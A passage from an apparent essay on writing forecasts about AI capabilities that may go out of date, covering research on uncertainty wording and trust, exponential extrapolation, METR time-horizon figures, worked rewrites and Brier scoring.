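Wording can also change what people do, at least in a game. Juanchich and colleagues note that players were more willing to evacuate when they read that a landslide had "a small probability" than when they read it was "unlikely". In a medical example from slides by Juanchich (2024), 91% of people would recommend a treatment with "a possibility" of working, but only 58% would recommend one with "a 30–35% chance". This comparison is weaker evidence about directionality, because "a possibility" doesn't specify a number.

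The choice of phrase can also suggest whether an estimate has risen or fallen. People more often described a 30% chance as "unlikely" after someone had said 50%, and as "a chance" after someone had said 10%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares this to describing a glass by how full it is when someone is about to fill it, and by how empty it is when it used to be fuller.

### What "yet", "still" and "so far" suggest

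"Yet" similarly suggests that a situation may change. In 1989, the linguist Sebastian Löbner analysed the German equivalents of "still" and "not yet" as describing a phase that began earlier and may end. Linguists disagree about whether the expectation of change is part of the meaning or something readers infer, but it is easy to notice when change is impossible. For example, "Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine" is true, but adding "yet" suggests that someone might.

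"So far" is a little more neutral than "still", because it mainly limits the claim to the evidence up to now. "Still" often adds impatience. For example, "AI still can't tell the time" suggests that AI should have learned by now.

These judgments are about how sentences sound. They don't show what probability or date a reader has in mind after reading that AI can't do something "yet". *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* comes closer to measuring that. In three studies using implicit tests, which infer associations without asking about them directly, people linked probability words with uncertainty that can change, and numbers with uncertainty that can't. A reader may therefore take "a 30% chance" as more settled than the forecaster intended. To test the effect of "yet", a researcher could show one group "AI cannot do this" and another "AI cannot do this yet",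 then ask both groups how likely AI is to do it within two years.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters sometimes leave out the range because they worry it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people.

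In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure and read that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, out of 7, was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence.

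Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number (−0.03), and the sentence lowered it slightly (−0.21). In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers saw a live BBC News article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a figure of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the number or the statisticians.

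In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a Covid-19 statistic, and found the same pattern with smaller effects. They also ran a study of 2,309 British people, some of whom read a forecast of the coming week's deaths instead of an estimate for the past week. People trusted the forecast about as much as the estimate. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the number, but the range didn't.

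Ranges may do so little harm to readers' trust partly because readers hardly notice them. The British study gave a forecast of 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081, yet people who saw the range rated the number no more uncertain than people who didn't. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers didn't see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. A writer who quotes METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore keep readers' trust but fail to convey how rough the estimate is.

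Readers are sometimes right to trust a number less, for example when the writer admits that it could be wrong but doesn't say by how much.

Other research has mostly also found that admitting uncertainty has little effect on average. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. Only seven were free of major design problems, and most used fictitious situations.

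An average effect on trust near zero can hide differences between readers. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust uncertain evidence less when it supports what they already believe. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes trials in which adding a margin of error to one version of a health message lowered its perceived trustworthiness in Norway, but not significantly in the United States.

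The effect of reporting uncertainty also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it slightly (by 0.12). Reporting uncertainty may therefore be worse for the credibility of AI forecasts than for that of unemployment figures, since experts' predictions about AI often differ by decades.

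Readers may trust researchers more when the researchers themselves admit the limits of their work. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated the scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists pointed out the limits of their own study. An AI company has more to gain from a good result than most cancer researchers do, so readers might give it less credit for admitting limits.

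### When the claim turns out to be wrong

Most of these experiments measure trust immediately, before anyone can know whether the claim will prove correct. For a statement about AI, readers' trust after the facts change matters more.

In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a fictitious announcement in which a health authority said a new Covid-19 vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. The participants then learned that the evidence had changed. Trust held up better if the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty didn't seem to harm trust, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

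*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a randomised trial in which people saw conflicting news about a vaccine after an initial announcement. They lost more trust in the communicator, and became less willing to be vaccinated, if the announcement had sounded certain.

These results are the most useful here for a writer whose claim may soon be out of date, but both experiments were about vaccines during a pandemic, when people were used to changing advice, and each involved only one reversal. AI forecasters may revise a date several times, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did, and readers could come to take repeated revisions as a sign that the forecaster doesn't know.

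### How people extend a curve

People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they imagine it adding the same amount each time. *Is my visualization better than yours?* calls this error "the exponential growth bias". In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value.

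Extending AI's time horizon in a straight line would produce a large error within two years. METR's figure for the best model rose from about 5 hours in late 2025 to about 40 in November 2026, a gain of 35 hours. Someone who adds another 35 hours a year expects 75 hours after one year and 110 after two. If the horizon instead doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 280 hours after one year and 1,900 after two. The straight-line forecast would be too low by a factor of nearly four in the first year and 17 in the second.

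A logarithmic chart should help readers project exponential growth, because it shows that growth as a straight line they can extend by eye. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested this in 2021 with epidemic curves. People underestimated future cases most on linear charts and were much more accurate on logarithmic ones.

Logarithmic charts make amounts harder to read. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* describes an experiment in which Americans saw a graph of Covid-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear graph answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic graph. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions.

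The two studies' findings on predictions probably differ because the growth was different. The 2021 experiment used exponential curves. By the time of the American study, deaths were no longer multiplying at their early rate, so extending a linear chart by eye worked quite well.

It is less clear whether the scale changes people's opinions. The American study found that worry and policy preferences differed with the scale, but a Canadian experiment, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support for Confinement*, found no effect on support for lockdowns.

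A reader who extends METR's logarithmic chart by eye will probably forecast well if time horizons keep growing exponentially, and guess too high if growth slows. On a linear chart, the same reader would probably guess far too low if the exponential trend continues. Whoever draws the chart therefore influences the reader's forecast by choosing the scale, even if the caption contains no prediction.

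## Writing a statement that may go out of date

After measuring a trend and checking its causes, a forecaster has to write up the result for people who may read it a year later. Six steps cover most of what those readers need. Experiments with readers support parts of them, but nobody has tested all six together.

1. Name the system, the test, the conditions and the date.
2. Keep what somebody observed apart from what the writer expects.
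3. Give the past rate of change and the period it covers.
4. Give a probability or a range that allows for little or no progress.
5. Name what would keep the trend going and what would stop it.
6. Say when, or after what event, somebody should check the statement again.

The statement "GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work" fails at the first step because it leaves out the test (METR's), the date (November 2026), the kind of task and the 50% success rate. The conditions also include anything the writer couldn't see or publish. For example, METR's study of Anthropic included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss after the company's redactions.

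The second step depends largely on tense. "Solved" and "failed" describe an observation, while "can" and "cannot" are riskier because someone reading them next year will assume they apply then. A dated sentence in the past tense avoids this, and the forecast can go in a separate sentence.

The third step matters most when a writer compares two rates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as quickly as a year earlier. Infobae gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Without those dates, a reader can't tell whether "twice as fast" means that progress is now unusually fast or used to be unusually slow. In August 2025 Greenblatt of Redwood Research let readers see how much the rate depended on the period by giving three doubling times for METR's horizon: about 135 days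 so far that year, 185 days in 2024, and 210 days over the longer run.

The fourth step takes some arithmetic. If METR's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach about 280 hours in November 2027, with a 90% interval from 100 to 750. That interval assumes the trend doesn't break. Lindy's Law gives a trend that has lasted four years a 20% chance of changing in the next one. Suppose half of those changes would leave the figure below 100 hours and the other half would take it above 750. The chance of ending up below 100 is then

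0.8 × 5% + 10% = 14%

or about one in seven, and the chance of ending up above 750 is the same. Someone who dates the trend from the first reasoning models, two years ago, would get one in five for each. Both numbers are crude, but leaving them out would tell readers that the trend is nearly certain to last.

The fifth step can be short. A writer citing METR's figure could mention METR's tentative finding of no serious bottleneck at Anthropic, and say that lower spending on chips or a legal limit would slow progress.

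The last step needs both an event and a date, because the event may never happen. For METR's figure, the event could be its next update and the date June 2027. The measure may also stop being meaningful. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wonders whether the time horizon will still make sense for work that takes several weeks, since people can usually divide such work into shorter tasks and do them at the same time.

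### Two futures

The writer then has to check that each sentence wouldn't mislead somebody reading it a year later, whether AI progress had stopped the day after publication or doubled in speed.

If progress stops, METR's best figure in November 2027 will still be about 40 hours. If the doubling time halves to about 65 days, the figure will be about 1,900 hours, close to a full working year. The statement "AI cannot do a month's work" would therefore be badly wrong if progress speeds up that much, while "AI will soon do a month's work" would be badly wrong if progress stops.

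The interval from 100 to 750 hours is wrong in both futures, because it includes neither 40 nor 1,900. No forecast with any content can be right in both, but a forecaster can warn readers that either could happen by adding the two one-in-seven chances.

thezvi applies a similar test to plans for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad one, and so is a plan that has no fallback if superintelligence takes longer.

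Empty sentences pass this test too easily. "AI may or may not improve," for example, will never mislead anyone. So a writer should also ask what result would prove the sentence wrong, or what a reader would do differently after reading it.

### Four sentences rewritten

*"AI cannot do professional work."* Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides better material:

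> In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees.

The new version names the models and reports a result instead of saying "cannot", so it will stay true whatever later models can do. It covers only one organisation's work, and that organisation judged the work itself, so it doesn't support a claim about every profession.

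Readers learn more from a report of partial successes than from a yes-or-no verdict. METR's task set in early 2026 had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A writer could have defended either "AI can do day-long tasks" or "AI cannot do day-long tasks", but either claim would have been less informative than those three numbers.

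*"AI cannot yet do research on its own."* The word "yet" promises a change without giving its size or date. OpenAI has published figures that can replace it:

> In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If their odds of success keep growing at that pace, the figure will be about 70% in May 2027. It would be nearly 90% at twice the pace, and still 46% if progress stopped.

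The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, a factor of 2.9. Multiplying by 2.9 again gives odds of 2.4, or a success rate of 71%. A longer version should add that OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, so that rate can change even if the models stay the same.

"Soon" is too vague in the forecast "AI will soon do a month's work unaided", because nobody can say when it has passed. "Unaided" is also wrong if the claim rests on METR's chart, which doesn't measure how long an AI works alone.

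> There is about a 75% chance that by the end of November 2027 METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours, about a working month. Its November 2026 figure was about 40 hours. This forecast is void if METR stops measuring.

Going from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings, or about nine months at the recent pace and 14 months at the older one. If the recent trend holds, the chance of reaching 160 hours within a year is about 84%. Allowing for a break in the trend, as before, lowers it to 77%. The clause about METR stopping is necessary because otherwise people would argue over whether a missing measurement counts as a failed forecast.

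*"AI is changing fast, so these results may be out of date."* Many papers contain a sentence like this, including the one by the two surgeons who graded chatbots' answers to seven questions. If a study of that kind had tested the free version of ChatGPT in March 2025, it could say:

> We asked the free version of ChatGPT these seven questions in March 2025. We have not tested later versions, which could do better or worse. Anyone who needs a current score can ask the same questions again.

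This is hardly longer, and it lets readers check how outdated the results are. It also rightly avoids promising improvement, because a company's new model sometimes scores lower than its old one.

### An assistant's answer and a policy brief

An AI assistant has an extra difficulty, because it writes today with information that stops at its training cutoff. If it can search, it should. If it can't, it should give the date of its information and say which way the answer has probably moved. Suppose somebody asks in early December 2026 how long a task AI can complete, and the assistant's training data end in March:

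> My information stops in March 2026 and I can't search. The highest estimate I know of is METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, which had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Newer models have probably passed it. At the pace of the previous three years, the figure would now be about 60 hours, but I don't know whether that pace continued. METR's time-horizon page should have a newer estimate.

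METR's figure in November was about 40 hours, so the estimate of 60 was 1.5 times as high as it should have been. If the assistant had given 12 hours as the current figure, its answer would have been less than a third of the true one. In a year without progress, the older figure would have been the better answer, so the assistant should give both. An assistant that doesn't know today's date should leave out the estimate, because it can't work out how much time has passed.

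A policy brief has a different reader, who has to decide something. It should therefore begin with the decision. Here is one for a government department that trains its own programmers:

> We recommend keeping the 2027 intake of trainee programmers at its present size and deciding the 2028 intake in June 2027. In November 2026 the best AI systems had about an even chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person a week. None of six leading systems met Epoch AI's standard for employees when tested on Epoch AI's own work. We see about a 75% chance that the task length at which the best systems have even odds will reach a month by the end of November 2027, and about one chance in seven that it will be less than 100 hours. The 2028 decision should come sooner if an AI system completes 30 of our own past jobs to the standard we expect of a junior programmer.

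The recommendation works in both cases. If AI stalls, the department still has its programmers. If progress doubles in speed, the department will have trained one intake too many, but it should see this from its own trial before it trains a second. A hospital that had followed Hinton's 2016 advice and stopped training radiologists would have had no such protection against a wrong forecast.

### Objections to all this qualifying

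Readers skip long qualifications and journalists cut them. Even the organisation that did the research may drop them. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised METR's first technical report on time horizons for carefully describing the limits of its findings, but complained that METR's blog and tweets left those limits out. Marcus is a harsh critic of the chart, but his worry was reasonable. Newsroom America cites *MIT Technology Review* as saying people often misread the original plot because its measures are complex.

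The remedy is to write a short form and a full form. The short form has to make sense on its own, because it's the part people will copy:

> In November 2026, the best AI system METR had tested had about an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a week.

That is one sentence, and it contains the date, the tester, the kind of task and the success rate. It makes no forecast. The full form adds one:

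> In November 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an even chance of finishing self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about a week, or 40 hours. From 2023 to 2025, this task length doubled about every 131 days for the best model. If that pace continues, it will reach about 280 hours in November 2027. We think there is about a one in seven chance that it will be under 100 hours, which includes no progress at all, and about the same chance that it will be over 750 hours. METR saw no shortage that would hold back Anthropic, a leading AI company, within a year, but was not confident of this. Lower spending on chips or a legal limit could slow progress. This forecast is due for review when METR next updates its estimate, or in June 2027 if it has not done so by then.

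Writing the full form first and then cutting it works best, because it makes the writer choose which conditions to drop. A link from the short form to the full one is useful but can't replace the conditions, because many readers won't follow it, as Wintle and colleagues found.

A second complaint is that honest ranges can be too wide to act on. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which nobody could use to plan a project. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

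But few decisions depend on the exact number. Suppose a manager wants to know whether the model's horizon exceeds an eight-hour working day. If we take METR's interval at face value and treat its lower half as part of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance is roughly 80%, which the manager can act on. When a range is too wide to use, the writer should find out which threshold matters to the reader and give the probability of crossing it.

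Forecasting less far ahead also narrows the range. With the volatility estimated from the scatter in METR's data, the top of the 90% interval is about 7.5 times the bottom after one year and 23 times after two. A forecaster can make a forecast for next year without predicting when exponential growth will end. It's enough to end the line on the chart at the last date the forecaster is willing to defend, so that readers don't assume the forecast extends to 2035.

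The most serious objection to warnings is that they let an author avoid being proved wrong. Someone who writes that AI "could" transform medicine "in the coming years" can claim to have been right if it happens and cautious if it doesn't. A deadline alone doesn't prevent this. Marcus quotes a prediction from spring 2025 that "within 12 months" AI would "do a reasonable job" on most of the messiest mental tasks that take over an hour. The 12 months are long past, but people could still argue about what counts as reasonable.

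Experts also list possibilities without giving odds. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an annual review by over 100 specialists, allows for AI slowing or reaching a plateau by 2030 as well as continuing to improve. The list is fair, and so many contributors would find it hard to agree on odds, but without them almost any outcome would fit the forecast. A qualification is worth including only if it states how likely something is, or what would happen if it were true.

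### Dates, logs and corrections

A published statement needs upkeep, and METR's time-horizon page is a good example of how to do it. By August 2026 its log had 17 dated entries, going back to March 2025. Readers can still see the results from both versions of the test and download the data. METR also warns that the page isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and names three recent ones it hasn't measured.

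Three kinds of change can affect a page like this, and each calls for a different response.

| What changed | Example | What to do with the old figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Keep it, with its date, beside the new one |
| The test | Time Horizon 1.1 replaced version 1.0 | Show old and new results for the same models |
| The writer found a mistake | METR's correction of March 2026 | Replace it, and say what was wrong and by how much |

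Readers who can't tell a change in the measurement from a change in the model may see progress where there was none. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes on the old test and 320 on the new one, though the model hadn't changed. In October 2026, Metavert found about 4.9 hours (294 minutes) in METR's data file, a figure that probably reflects the March correction.

The mistake was in the curve that METR fits to each model's results. METR had included a penalty on steep curves, a common technique called regularization, so each model's success rate seemed to fall more gradually than it really did as tasks got longer. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, which made growth look slightly faster than it was. Judging only by the change in Claude Opus 4.5's figure, correcting the mistake would lengthen the 131-day doubling time by two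 or three days.

In its log entry of March 3, METR said only that it had corrected a regularization mistake affecting its measurements. Anyone who had quoted a figure in February couldn't tell from that entry whether the figure was now too high or too low. On March 20 METR published a fuller account that gave the size and direction of the change, and it looked for other weaknesses. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Assuming the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes also lowered the horizon, from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's results, because the fitted curve could be steeper without those failures.

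The fuller account is a good model for a correction, and the log entry would have been better with one more sentence from it. The page also lacked a date for its next review. By October, according to Metavert, it had no entries after May 8, although companies had released stronger models since then. A line such as "next update expected by November" would have helped readers judge how far to trust the top of the chart.

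Writers of long reports can update the parts that age fastest between full editions. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Its leaders wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October, reasoning models had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to tools that millions of people used every day. The report's *First key update* (2025), published that month, covered capabilities and risks, and its *Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, covered safeguards. The next full edition appeared on February 3, 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

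Separate updates are quick to produce, but a reader who finds only the January 2025 edition won't know about them unless it carries a notice. Dates can also confuse readers. The Australian government's page for the first update gives a publication date of October 15, 2025, and an "updated" date of June 1, 2026. A reader who notices only the later date could think the evidence is eight months newer than it is. Adding the date of the latest evidence considered would prevent this.

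Interim updates also can't help when the original sentence was too vague to check. For example, the February 2026 edition contained the remark that AI couldn't carry out "lengthy projects" on its own. When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart seventeen days later, nobody could tell whether that remark needed an update.

### Scoring old forecasts

When new evidence arrives, a forecaster should add a new forecast and keep the old one, so that readers can compare both with what happens. In January 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, then raised the forecast to more than 100 in March, after Claude Opus 4.6. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is 1.7 times the first forecast, while the second forecast is at least 2.5 times METR's figure. The January forecast has therefore been more accurate so far, though this may still change because METR has since changed its tasks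 and December isn't over.

It helps to write down what each view predicts. In August 2025 Greenblatt revisited an argument for very fast progress that he had found fairly compelling. If it had been right, AI might have reached a horizon of about eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

For forecasts with probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score,

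(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The 75% forecast about METR's working month will score 0.06 if it comes true and 0.56 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by admitting ignorance.

A writer can also check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 80% of the events a forecaster rates at 80% should occur. But this check takes more forecasts than most writers make. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 80% has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, since one surprise can make a whole year's predictions too low, so ten of them may contain little more information than two or three independent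 ones.
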